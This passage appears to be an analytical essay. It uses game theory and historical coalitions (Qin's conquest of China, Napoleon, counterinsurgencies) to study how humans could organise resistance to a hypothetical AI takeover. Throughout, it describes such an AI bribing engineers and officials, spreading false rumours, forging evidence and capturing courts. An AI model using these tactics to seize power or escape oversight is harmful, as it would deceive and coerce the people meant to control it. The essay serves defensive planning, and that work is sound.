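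Christensen and Snyder (1990) argue in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* that European powers rushed into war together in 1914 but left one another to face Germany in the 1930s because their leaders' beliefs about war had changed. In 1914, leaders thought attackers had the advantage, so they expected that an ally could collapse within weeks unless its partners fought at once. In the 1930s, leaders thought defence was easy, so each hoped that another country could hold Germany off.

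Buck-passing of this kind looks like chicken. In the earlier example without a reward, one resister had a 70% chance of success and two had 75%, so staying out was worth 70 and joining in 65. A state that sees its ally's chances this way will leave the ally to fight. But if the ally's real chance is 20%, staying out is worth only 20 and joining in is still worth 65, so each state would do better to fight whatever the other did. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, so the leaders who had relied on French defences seem to have treated the situation as chicken because they overestimated France's chances. A state may also stay out because it is poor or unready, which its estimate of its allies' strength would not explain.

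Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argues that many states join a stronger power for gain and not, as is commonly thought, out of fear. States balance mainly to protect what they have, while opportunists join the winning side for a share of the spoils, often when nobody is threatening them. Mussolini, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when it was nearly beaten.

The distinction matters because frightened and greedy states may sign the same treaty while playing different games:

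| Behaviour | Game it suggests | Why the match may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Stag hunt in which states trust one another, or no dilemma | The conqueror may have attacked first and left no choice |
| Buck-passing | Chicken | In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would also stay out if others did |
| Bandwagoning from fear | Stag hunt without trust, or deadlock if resistance is hopeless | Rulers may exaggerate their fear to excuse a profitable deal |
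| Bandwagoning for profit | Prisoner's dilemma, or deadlock if the state wants the conqueror to win | A reward can tempt a state that would have fought with reliable allies |

Some cases fit two rows. When Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939, he left Britain and France to fight Germany and also gained eastern Poland. Germany invaded the Soviet Union 22 months later.

Balance-of-power theory holds that enough states tend to resist a rising power to keep it from taking over. Most of the evidence for it comes from modern Europe. Wohlforth, Little, Kaufman and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, looked at eight other cases covering more than two thousand years, including the rise of Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin. They found no general tendency towards balance. Coalitions often came too late or not at all, because states left the fighting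 to one another or disagreed about who was most dangerous, and some conquerors were good at absorbing what they won. Eight cases are too few to give the odds that a coalition will form against a new kind of threat, but they show that a coalition can't be counted on.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

In the fourth century BC, seven large states competed for control of what is now China. Qin, in the west, had reformed its army and government and was becoming the strongest. Its rivals knew this, and diplomats argued for decades over whether to unite against Qin or make terms with it. Most of the story comes from the historian Sima Qian, who wrote more than a century after Qin's victory. Some of the speeches and casualty figures he reports are hard to believe.

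Qin's rivals could win when they fought together. Between 298 and 296 BC, Qi, Han and Wei broke through the pass that guarded Qin's heartland and forced Qin to return territory. In 247 BC, a general from Wei led the armies of five states to another victory. So the states on Qin's border were probably in something close to a stag hunt, at least for a time. But the coalitions didn't last, and Qin worked hard to break them.

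One of Qin's methods was to make offers to one member of the coalition at a time. According to Sima Qian, a Qin minister promised the king of Chu 600 li of land (a li was a little over 400 metres) if he broke off his alliance with Qi. The king did so, and the minister then claimed to have offered only six. Chu attacked Qin in anger, without its ally, and lost. The story may have been embellished, but it illustrates the risk an engineer would run by helping an AI in return for a promise of later payment.

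Qin also paid individuals. After its defeat in 247 BC, it sent agents to Wei with gold to spread a rumour that the victorious general wanted the throne, and the king of Wei removed him from command. Ten years later, an adviser told the king of Qin that he could ruin his rivals' plans by bribing their leading ministers, at a cost of no more than 300,000 pieces of gold. A minister who takes such a bribe can be in deadlock while his country is in a stag hunt, and anyone who treats the state as a single player will then misread its behaviour.

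The rivals were also slow to agree on the danger. In 284 BC, several of them joined with Qin to attack Qi, then the strongest state in the east, and nearly destroyed it. Qin's neighbours thus helped it remove the rival best able to oppose it.

Qi recovered, but it had learned to stay out of other states' wars. In 260 BC, Zhao asked Qi for grain during an enormous battle with Qin. An adviser warned that Zhao protected Qi as the lips protect the teeth. The king refused, Zhao lost, and Qi remained at peace for 39 more years. From 230 BC, Qin conquered Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu and Yan in turn, and Qi did not intervene. Qi's chief minister had accepted Qin's gold and advised against preparing for war. In 221 BC, Qi surrendered without a fight.

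Staying out was a mistake for Qi, but less obviously one for the king who refused the grain. If he had known that Qi would survive for another 39 years, and had cared about each year 5% less than the one before, he would have given its fall about 14% of the weight of an immediate conquest. Qi was the state farthest from Qin, which put it last in line. A state in that position benefits most and longest from others' resistance, but has no allies left when its turn comes. Qi's position resembled chicken or a prisoner's dilemma early on and deadlock at the end.

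Victoria Tin-bor Hui (2005), in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe*, attributes Qin's success to its reforms as well as its skill at dividing opponents, so bribery and buck-passing may not fully explain the outcome. Qin might have beaten a firmer coalition, though its defeats in 296 and 247 BC suggest otherwise.

Napoleon's opponents made similar mistakes but survived long enough to correct them. Prussia stood aside in 1805 while he defeated Austria and Russia, then accepted Hanover from him. In 1806, it discovered that he had offered Hanover back to Britain. It went to war before its Russian ally could help, and he crushed its army within weeks. In 1813, after five coalitions had failed, Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sweden and Britain finally fought him at the same time and won.

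### When staying out is as dangerous as fighting

All these games assume that a person or state that doesn't resist avoids the harm that resisting brings. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, argue that this is false in many civil wars. Governments that fight rebels often can't tell who the rebels are, so they burn villages, shell whole districts and arrest people on rumours. A villager who stays at home is exposed to all of this, while a rebel may have a weapon, a hiding place and comrades who warn her of approaching soldiers.

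They support the argument with the history of several counterinsurgencies, evidence from a region of Greece during its civil war, and records of the Phoenix Program, a campaign by the United States and South Vietnam against the Viet Cong's civilian organisation. In those records, people listed on thin evidence were in at least as much danger as confirmed members. The records reflect officials' suspicions and mistakes, so they are an imperfect measure of who was involved, but if officials often targeted the wrong people, that supports the argument.

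In the engineers' prisoner's dilemma, a resister's payoffs are R = 30 and S = 10, and a defector's are T = 36 and P = 20. If the AI's reprisals are indiscriminate, anyone who doesn't resist also suffers an expected loss of d, so T and P both fall by d. If d is between 6 and 10, the game is a stag hunt. If d is above 10, resisting is better whatever the other engineer does. Kalyvas and Kocher conclude that scholars of civil war have spent too much effort explaining why people join rebellions despite the temptation to free ride, when free riding may offer no safety.

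People who stay out of a resistance are at risk when the government cannot identify its enemies. When it can, they are safe and are again tempted to leave the resisting to others. An AI with access to phones, cameras and bank records might know who was resisting. It could then leave everyone else alone, and it would have a good reason to, because indiscriminate reprisals would drive more people to resist.

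The threat of extinction by an AI doesn't remove free riding in the way that indiscriminate violence does. In the wars Kalyvas and Kocher studied, a villager could reduce her own risk by joining the rebels. If a victorious AI would kill resisters and bystanders alike, joining the resistance protects a person only so far as it makes the AI less likely to win. One person among millions hardly changes those odds, so even a small risk from resisting could keep her at home.

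### What carries over to an AI

Like the marchers, most people facing an AI would have a tiny effect on the result and only a rough idea of how many others would act. News about turnout could make them more or less likely to join. The Hong Kong and climate experiments give a reason to expect strangers to free ride when enough others seem likely to take part. But those protesters risked little and knew there would be other marches. Failure against an AI could be final, which makes the situation more like a stag hunt. It could also harm each person much more, which makes it worse to act when too few others do.

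The closest parallel to the AI's offers is the gold that Qin gave, often secretly, to officials who could do more for it than whole armies. Qin's agents had to travel to each court and find out whom to approach, but an AI could write to every useful official in the world in one afternoon. An AI might also need less time to prevail than earlier powers did. Qin took more than a century to conquer its rivals, and Napoleon's enemies had about two decades of defeats to learn from.

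A rising AI's opponents would have some advantages too. Qin had its own peasants and soldiers, whereas an AI that still depends on human engineers needs cooperation from people on the other side. It can't live off its own territory while it conquers its opponents one by one.

Conquerors also usually wanted to keep the conquered alive to farm and pay taxes. Qi's subjects survived the end of their state, and many may have cared little who ruled them. People disagree about whether an AI would keep its subjects alive, and past conquests provide no evidence either way.

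## Choosing the remedy that fits the game

A king who left a coalition against Qin because he feared that his allies would leave first might have stayed if they had sent him troops. Troops would not have been enough for a king who left because he valued Qin's land more than a shared victory, but a threat of attack from his former allies might have kept him in. Anyone trying to hold people together against an AI has to know why they might leave, because a remedy for one reason can be useless or harmful for another.

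### Treaties with inspectors and treaties without

In the 1980s, scholars of international relations used games to explain why some treaties need inspectors and others don't. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, says that states in a prisoner's dilemma must monitor one another and be able to make cheats comply. When states only want to avoid the same bad outcome, such as a collision between aircraft, a convention is enough, because a state that breaks it immediately harms itself. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warns against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, since the solutions to different problems lead to different institutions. Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, adds that multilateral arrangements can work well for coordination but not for problems like the prisoner's dilemma.

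The same reasoning gives each of the engineers' games its own remedy:

| Game | What prevents joint resistance | Remedy | What it could mean for the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by defecting whatever the other does | Enforcement | A penalty for taking the AI's reward |
| Stag hunt | Each doubts that the other will resist | Reassurance | Evidence that the other will cut her line |
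| Chicken | Each would rather leave the risk to the other | Assigned roles or a rota | An agreement about who cuts |
| Deadlock | Both prefer the AI's reward to a joint fight | Better odds or a worse offer | A way to disable the backup power |

Stein says little about the stag hunt, because he expects states to reach the outcome they all prefer once they know one another's preferences. He allows that some states need "assurance regimes", such as extradition treaties, to supply that knowledge. His view is too optimistic in the engineers' case. Macintosh's objection to Sen also applies to it, since two people who know that both would like to resist may still not trust each other to do it.

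### Penalties now and penalties after victory

The table shows how different measures would affect the engineers' prisoner's dilemma, where one resister has a 20% chance of stopping the AI and two have a 40% chance. The last column shows how confident each engineer would need to be that her colleague will resist before she would do the same.

| Measure | R | T | S | P | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
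| None | 30 | 36 | 10 | 20 | None is enough |
| Fine of 40 for defectors if humans win | 30 | 28 | 10 | 20 | 83% |
| Fine of 100 for defectors if humans win | 30 | 16 | 10 | 20 | 42% |
| Bonus of 40 for resisters if humans win | 46 | 36 | 18 | 20 | 17% |
| Penalty of 8 for defecting, paid at once | 30 | 28 | 10 | 12 | 50% |
| Penalty of 15 for defecting, paid at once | 30 | 21 | 10 | 5 | 0% |
| Chance of winning together raised to 80% | 70 | 36 | 10 | 20 | 23% |

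The fine of 40 lowers T by only 8 and doesn't lower P at all, since nobody can collect a fine after both engineers have defected and the AI has won. The game becomes a stag hunt in which an engineer has reason to cooperate only if she is at least 83% sure that her colleague will. A larger fine lowers that threshold, but no fine of this kind can rule out joint defection, because an engineer who is certain that her colleague will defect has no reason to fear a human court.

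A penalty of 8 paid at once lowers T by the same amount as the fine of 40 and also lowers P. With a penalty of 15, each engineer does better by resisting whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other. If both resist, neither pays the penalty.

The bonus does much more than a fine of the same size because it makes resisting alone less bad. An engineer who resists by herself has a one-in-five chance of winning and collecting it, and if both resist, the chance is two in five. A bonus of more than 50 would make resisting the better choice in every case. After a victory almost everyone will claim to have resisted, but if half of all defectors managed to collect the bonus of 40, the required confidence would rise only from 17% to 25%.

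The remedy in the last row involves no reward or punishment. If someone finds a way to disable the data centre's backup power, so that two cut lines are much more likely to be fatal, the engineers move from a prisoner's dilemma to an easy stag hunt. Their payoff from resisting together also more than doubles, whereas a penalty leaves it at 30. An organiser with limited time might therefore do more good by looking for a way to disable the backup power than by threatening the engineers with penalties.

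### When reassurance backfires

Reassurance changes what people expect of one another, so its effect depends on how they respond to those expectations. This table gives an engineer's expected payoff from each choice at four levels of confidence in her colleague, using the chances of winning from earlier sections.

| Chance that the other resists | Stag hunt: resist | Stag hunt: defect | Chicken: resist | Chicken: defect | Prisoner's dilemma: resist | Prisoner's dilemma: defect |
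|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 21.6 | 61 | 25.6 | 12 | 21.6 |
| 50% | 40 | 28 | 65 | 48 | 20 | 28 |
| 80% | 58 | 32.8 | 68 | 64.8 | 26 | 32.8 |
| 95% | 67 | 35.2 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 29 | 35.2 |

In the stag hunt, raising her confidence from 10% to 50% makes resisting the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better for her at every level of confidence, although its advantage shrinks as her confidence grows.

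In chicken, reassurance can destroy existing resistance. An engineer who is 80% sure of her colleague does better to resist, in case he fails. If a well-meaning organiser convinces her that he is 95% certain to cut his line, she does better to take the AI's reward and leave the cutting to him. If the organiser tells him the same about her, neither of them cuts a line, each gets 20 instead of 70, and the chance of human victory falls from 80% to zero. People do sometimes respond this way, as the Hong Kong students did who marched less when they expected more people to march.

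The best rumour for the AI to spread therefore also depends on the game. In a stag hunt, it would tell each engineer that the other had sold out. In chicken, it would tell each that the other had already decided to cut the power and didn't need help. A false message of solidarity is harder to recognise as sabotage than a false report of betrayal, and people who value solidarity would probably pass it on without being paid.

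### Deciding who takes the risk

When one resister is enough, a group gains most by knowing who it will be. In the earlier example where any one of ten people could stop the AI, if each person guesses whether someone else will act, there is a 10% chance that nobody resists, and each person gets 90 on average. If they draw lots and everyone accepts the result, the person who has to act gets 90 and the other nine get 100. She does no worse than she would by guessing, and she has no reason to back out because she knows that nobody else will act.

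Assigning roles can leave too few people resisting. In the data centre that can barely run on one line, the engineers get a slightly higher total payoff if both resist than if they toss a coin to decide who does. The rest of humanity also does better with two resisters, since victory is more likely and other people don't share the engineers' risks.

Stein points out that chicken differs from other games of this kind because there are two ways to solve it. The players can coordinate on one of the two equilibria, which then holds without enforcement. Or they can agree to accept their second-best outcome, which here means that both resist, but then each is tempted to cheat, so they need enforcement. In the data centre, an immediate penalty of more than 6 would be enough. That might be worth imposing if a second resister adds ten percentage points to the chance of victory, but not if she adds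 two.

A rota suits a recurring danger. If the AI needs a new permit every month, five officials can take turns refusing it, so that each takes the risk about twice a year. Each needs a deputy who will refuse the permit if the official hasn't done so by a fixed time, because people fall ill or lose their nerve. The list must stay secret from the AI. If it learns whose turn it is, it can make one person an enormous offer instead of large offers to all five.

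### Changing a fight that people don't want

In deadlock, the engineers have only a 20% chance even if they resist together, so each prefers the reward of 20 to joint resistance worth 10, and reassurance doesn't help. A penalty can leave them worse off. If both would lose 15 at once for defecting, T falls to 9 and P to 5, and the game looks like a stag hunt in which each must be 91% confident that the other will resist. But joint resistance is still worth only 10, so each ends up with half of what she had before the penalty if both resist, and a quarter if both defect.

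Raising the joint chance of victory from 20% to 40% makes the game a stag hunt with a required confidence of 81%. Making the AI's reward worthless also produces a stag hunt, with a required confidence of 50%, but each engineer then gets 10 if both resist and 0 if both defect, so the change leaves her worse off either way. Doing both lowers the required confidence to 17% and makes joint resistance worth 30. People can reduce the reward's value by publishing cases in which the AI cheated its helpers, by tracing and freezing its payments, or by refusing to accept whatever it pays with. None of these requires the engineers to trust each other beforehand.

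Outsiders could also pay the engineers to take a gamble that is otherwise bad for them. If each resister got a bonus of 100 after a victory, joint resistance would be worth 30 to each and the required confidence would be 77%. A one-in-five chance of stopping an AI takeover could be worth far more to everyone else than to two people who would probably lose their lives or jobs in the attempt. In that case it is reasonable for the engineers to refuse until the rest of the world offers them enough.

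Better odds of success make resistance even less attractive to an engineer who wants the AI to win, because success is the outcome she dislikes. If others find out in time, the sensible response is to give her job to someone else.

### What a penalty tells people

A new penalty can also lead people to think that many others have been misbehaving. Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2011) tested this in *Sanctions that Signal*, with 243 participants at the University of Siena in Italy. Their game had many equilibria. Two people each chose an effort level between 110 and 170, and each earned the lower of the two levels minus 0.85 times her own. An extra unit of effort therefore paid off only for someone at least 85% sure that her partner would match it. A third person earned a quarter of the lower effort, so all three wanted it to be high.

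The pairs played two rounds, without learning the result of the first before playing the second. In one version, nothing changed between rounds. In another, the experimenters deducted half a point in the second round for every unit of effort below 170, which reduced the required confidence from 85% to 35%. In the last version, the third person saw both efforts from the first round and decided, at a small cost to himself, whether to impose the same penalty.

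People tried harder when the experimenters introduced the penalty than without it. They also seemed to expect more of their partners, though the evidence for that was weaker. When the third person chose the penalty, its effect depended on how people had behaved in the first round. Those who had made little effort responded about as strongly as to the experimenters' penalty. For those who had made a considerable effort, Galbiati and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of the chosen penalty from that of having no penalty. Someone who had made little effort could suppose that the penalty was meant for her, but someone who had made a considerable effort knew that she had not been the problem, so she had reason to conclude that her partner was.

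The conclusion people drew was mostly wrong. The third players imposed penalties on 29 of 49 pairs, and those pairs had behaved about as well as the others. The samples were small, with some comparisons resting on about ten observations. In the published version, Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2013) claim only that the signal significantly reduces the effect of sanctions. They also considered whether people were retaliating against an unkind third player, but only two of 58 cases looked like retaliation.

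In the engineers' stag hunt, this is a reason to avoid small penalties. An immediate loss of 5 for defecting lowers the confidence an engineer needs in her colleague from 23% to 11%. But suppose she was 40% sure of her colleague and takes the announcement of the penalty as a sign that people are selling out. If her confidence drops to 10%, she defects, though she would have resisted before the announcement. A penalty of more than 10 avoids the problem, because she then does better to resist even if she is certain that her colleague won't. Galbiati and colleagues also think a deterrent penalty would presumably override the signal, though it might be expensive to enforce and people might find it unjust.

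How a penalty is adopted can also change what people infer from it. Galbiati and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld, in which mild sanctions raised contributions to a common fund more when the group had voted for them. A vote shows each member how many others want to cooperate. A vote among engineers on a penalty for helping an AI might do the same, but holding one can also suggest that there is already trouble. It would be safest to make the penalty a routine part of contracts before anyone receives an offer from the AI.

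Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, mention evidence from private contracts that coercive sanctions can crowd out people's own ways of holding one another to their word. Colleagues who already watch out for each other might therefore do so less once a distant authority starts to do it for them.

### Who collects the penalty if the AI runs the courts?

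An immediate penalty works only if someone can impose it while the contest is still going on. If the AI has taken over the police database, bribed the prosecutor or frightened the judge, there may be no one to do it. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a probability h that someone will impose the penalty of 15. If the game starts as a prisoner's dilemma, resisting becomes better whatever her colleague does only if h is above two thirds. Between 40% and two thirds the game becomes a stag hunt, and below 40% it remains a prisoner's dilemma.

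The AI might also use the penalty against its opponents. With access to bank records and messages, it could make a loyal engineer look like a collaborator. If the authorities punish 90% of collaborators and 30% of honest people, the penalty of 15 influences her choice only as much as a penalty of 9 applied without error, which is too small to make resisting the better choice in every case. Resisting would also leave her worse off than before, because she might lose 15 anyway. So a law against collaboration needs evidence that the AI can't forge, such as testimony from people who were in the room.

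An AI may be able to block penalties against its helpers during the conflict. Even if it controls every court, it can't prevent people from punishing them after a human victory, but that threat is weakest when victory looks unlikely, so it often isn't strong enough to deter them.

Two arrangements partly avoid the difficulty. One is punishment by people the AI would find hard to capture, such as colleagues, friends and relatives. If ten people each withdraw help or company worth 1.5 to a collaborator, she loses 15 without any court action. Punishing her is itself a small collective action problem, since each of the ten gives something up for the benefit of all, but a mild sense of loyalty may be enough to outweigh a small sacrifice.

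The other is a deposit. Before any offer arrives, each engineer gives a trustee something worth 15 to her, which the trustee returns only if she resists. Nobody then has to catch a collaborator or take anything from her, because she has already given it up. An AI could bribe the trustee to return the deposit even if she collaborated, so the engineers would need a trustee it couldn't reach.

An AI can also raise its offer. With the penalty of 15, resisting stays the better choice in every case while the reward is below 25. Between 25 and about 31 the engineers are in a stag hunt, and just above 31 they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. So the penalty raises the reward an AI must offer each collaborator, which matters most if it needs thousands of them and has little to give. An AI that needs only one irreplaceable engineer can probably offer the extra.

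### Repetition and the last round

Repeated play can partly enforce cooperation without a court. In Skyrms's example, described earlier, a 60% chance of another round turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because a player who betrays a partner loses that partner's cooperation in later rounds. Skyrms traces the idea to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people would let a known breaker of agreements into their society only by mistake.

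Skyrms stresses that this leaves the players with a problem of trust. In his repeated game, a player has to be 67% sure that his partner is following the cooperative policy before following it is his better choice, so someone who prepares for the worst will always defect. The required confidence falls to 50% if the chance of another round rises to two thirds, and to 11% if it rises to 90%.

The engineers' case is similar. Suppose the AI makes a series of demands, such as falsifying a safety log each month, and each has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. If both engineers refuse until one of them gives in, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of another demand is above 37.5%. When that chance is above about 62%, resisting is the better choice for an engineer who is 50% sure her colleague will resist.

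That may not describe a takeover. A textbook chapter, *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, gives the standard result that players who reason through a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round never cooperate. In the last round nobody can punish a betrayal, so both defect. Since they will defect then anyway, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. For a related reason, Stein doubts that repetition will make states cooperate. States can disappear, so they treat international politics as a game that may end, and the stakes are usually high enough that, without an agreement, fear of exploitation makes them defect.

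But the game depends on whether the engineers know which round is the last. If the AI has a 50% chance each month of settling the contest, the game is a stag hunt with a required confidence of 71%. An AI that can choose its moment could make small demands for months and then one large demand that settles the contest. If the engineers guess that this demand is the last, they have no future cooperation to lose. Their past cooperation might still have taught them something about each other. The same textbook chapter reports that people cooperate more in repeated games with a known end when they are uncertain how inclined the other player is to cooperate. An engineer who has seen her colleague refuse eleven small demands has good reason to expect a twelfth refusal, though by then the AI also knows whom it has to frighten.

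Repetition also gives people time to choose whom they work with. Skyrms describes a model he developed with Robin Pemantle, in which stag hunters and hare hunters start by meeting at random and return more often to partners who gave them good payoffs. Stag hunters learn to hunt together and do well, and hare hunters gradually imitate them, if people change partners faster than they change habits. He finds that groups with fixed partners usually end up hunting hare. If the AI can't see who asks to work with whom, an organiser could do more by letting reliable people form their own shifts than by urging a fixed team to trust each other.

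In another of his examples, one central person deals with everyone else and changes strategy less often than they do. If that person switches to hunting stag or to hunting hare, everyone will probably be doing the same two rounds later. Someone in that position, perhaps a shift manager or a union secretary, would be the best person to reassure, but also the best for the AI to buy off.

### Agreeing on terms before enforcing them

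Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to matching each problem to one game. He argues that before states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one, and that there are nearly always many possible agreements that they rank differently. Most attempts at cooperation therefore begin as a bargaining problem and only then become an enforcement problem, which he models as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He also finds that analysts who pick a single game spend most of their effort arguing about the players' preferences and what "cooperate" means.

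In his model, relying on repetition has a drawback. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they can enforce an agreement more easily, but they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, since they will live with those terms for years. A forum post, *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, also argues that repeated games have several equilibria and that players prefer different ones.

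Resisters would have to bargain too. Governments that agreed to shut down their data centres would still argue about whose to close first and who would pay for the lost hospitals and factories. The two engineers in the chicken example would argue about who resists and gets 60, and who leaves it to the other and gets 76. If they argue until the AI has installed backup power, a lone resister's chance of success drops from 70% to 20%. Neither can then leave the job to the other, and each has to trust the other to act. In a final contest, repetition can't enforce cooperation, but people might at least have less reason to hold out for better terms.

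Diagnosing the game is still useful despite Fearon's objection, because the payoffs determine which agreements people will keep. But the objection means a remedy needs someone with the standing to propose a particular plan, such as "you cut the north line at nine and I cut the south line." A call like "We must resist together" leaves people to bargain over who does what.

### Different games in one workplace

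People who receive the same offer can be in different games, because they differ in how much they value victory, money and loyalty. Stein considers groups in which some players do better to defect whatever happens and others would cooperate if they were sure the rest would. He suggests that the first kind should have to accept binding limits, while the second need only an assurance that those limits hold.

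Suppose two engineers have the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, except that loyalty lowers one engineer's T from 36 to 28. She would resist with a reliable partner, but she can see that he will defect, so she defects too and both get 20. If he alone faces an immediate penalty of 11 for defecting, he resists whatever she does. Once she knows this, she resists too, and both get 30. It could be difficult to identify who needs the penalty, since he has every reason to hide it. Applying the penalty to both engineers avoids this problem, and the loyal engineer loses nothing unless she takes the rule as a sign that he is unreliable.

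In a mixed group, too much reassurance that others will resist can reduce resistance. Suppose that among 100 technicians, 50 will resist if they expect at least 40 others to do so, as in a stag hunt. Another 30 will resist if they expect fewer than 60 others to, as in chicken, and the remaining 20 want the AI's reward in any case. If everyone expects little resistance, only the 30 resist. If everyone expects 60 resisters, the 50 resist along with ten of the 30, which makes 60 as expected. But if an organiser convinces everyone that 80 will resist, the 30 stay out and only the 50 resist.

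Reassurance can therefore do no more in this group than accurately forecast that 60 people will come. If success requires 70, the organiser will need a penalty, a bonus or a list of names to bring in at least ten more of the people who would rather leave it to others. She could tell the cautious half that everyone is coming and the others that hardly anyone is, but the technicians talk to one another and would stop believing either message once they compared them.

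An organiser can persuade both potential free riders and frightened technicians by telling them that the plan will succeed only if everyone on the list acts. The free rider learns that nobody will do her share for her, and the technician learns that the others have the same reason to act. The claim is true only if the plan needs every person, and such a plan fails if one of them doesn't turn up.

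### Choosing without knowing the game

Nobody will know an engineer's payoffs exactly, so it helps to know what each remedy does if the game has been misidentified. The next table applies several remedies to all four games. Each percentage is the confidence the engineer needs in her colleague after the change. Without any remedy, she needs 23% in the stag hunt.

| Remedy | Chicken | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
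|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make her 95% sure that the other will resist | She defects | She resists | She still defects | She still defects |
| Penalty of 15 for defecting, paid at once | She resists | She resists | She resists | 91%, and both end up worse off |
| Fine of 40 for defecting if humans win | She resists | 19% | 83% | No change |
| Bonus of 40 for resisting if humans win | She resists | 3% | 17% | No change |
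| Cost of resisting cut from 10 to 3 | She resists | 7% | 75% | Still deadlock |
| Joint chance of victory raised by 20 points | She resists | 16% | 42% | 81% |
| AI's reward made worthless | Indifferent if the other resists | She resists | She resists | 50%, and both end up worse off |

Raising the joint chance of victory is the only remedy that helps in every game without leaving the engineers worse off if the diagnosis is wrong. An immediate penalty works in three of the games but does harm in deadlock, where people have the best reason to refuse. Making the AI's reward worthless has the same drawback, unless the AI was never going to pay, in which case the engineers lose nothing by finding out. Reassurance is the remedy most likely to fail if the diagnosis is wrong, but people will be tempted to try it first because it is the easiest to offer. These results depend on the numbers in the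 examples, and a smaller improvement in the odds of victory would leave some of the games unchanged.

Another remedy that works in more than one game is a switch with two keys, which cuts both lines if both engineers turn their keys and does nothing otherwise. Neither engineer can end up resisting alone or betray a partner who has acted. In the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, each engineer does better to turn her key, since joint resistance is worth more to her than joint defection. In deadlock, neither turns her key and nobody is harmed. In chicken, the switch may fail, because an engineer who thinks her colleague would otherwise cut his line alone has a reason to refuse. The AI must not be able to tamper with the switch. It must also not be able to see who turned a key, or an engineer whose colleague refused would be exposed as an opponent.

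Someone who has to act before she is sure of the game could work through these steps:

1. Improve the odds of joint success and collect evidence about whether the AI keeps its promises. Better odds help in every game, and the evidence may show that the offer was worthless from the start.
2. Ask whether people would rather all resist or all accept the offer. If they would rather all accept, don't punish them for it. Change the odds, the offer or the people in the key positions.
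3. Ask what each person would do if she were certain that the others would resist. If she would join them, show her evidence that they will, preferably something that would have cost them a lot to fake.
4. If she would leave it to them, ask whether she would act if nobody else did. If so, settle who acts and who the deputy is, and don't tell her that plenty of others are ready.
5. If she would defect in either case, use penalties or bonuses. Make them large enough to work without trust, agree on them before anyone comes under suspicion, and check who will still be able to deliver them if the AI gains ground.
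6. If the answers differ from person to person or nobody can get honest ones, use a plan that takes effect only when everyone in it has committed, and tell each person truthfully that it can't work without her.
7. Assume that the AI will notice and raise its offer, and go through the questions again when it does.
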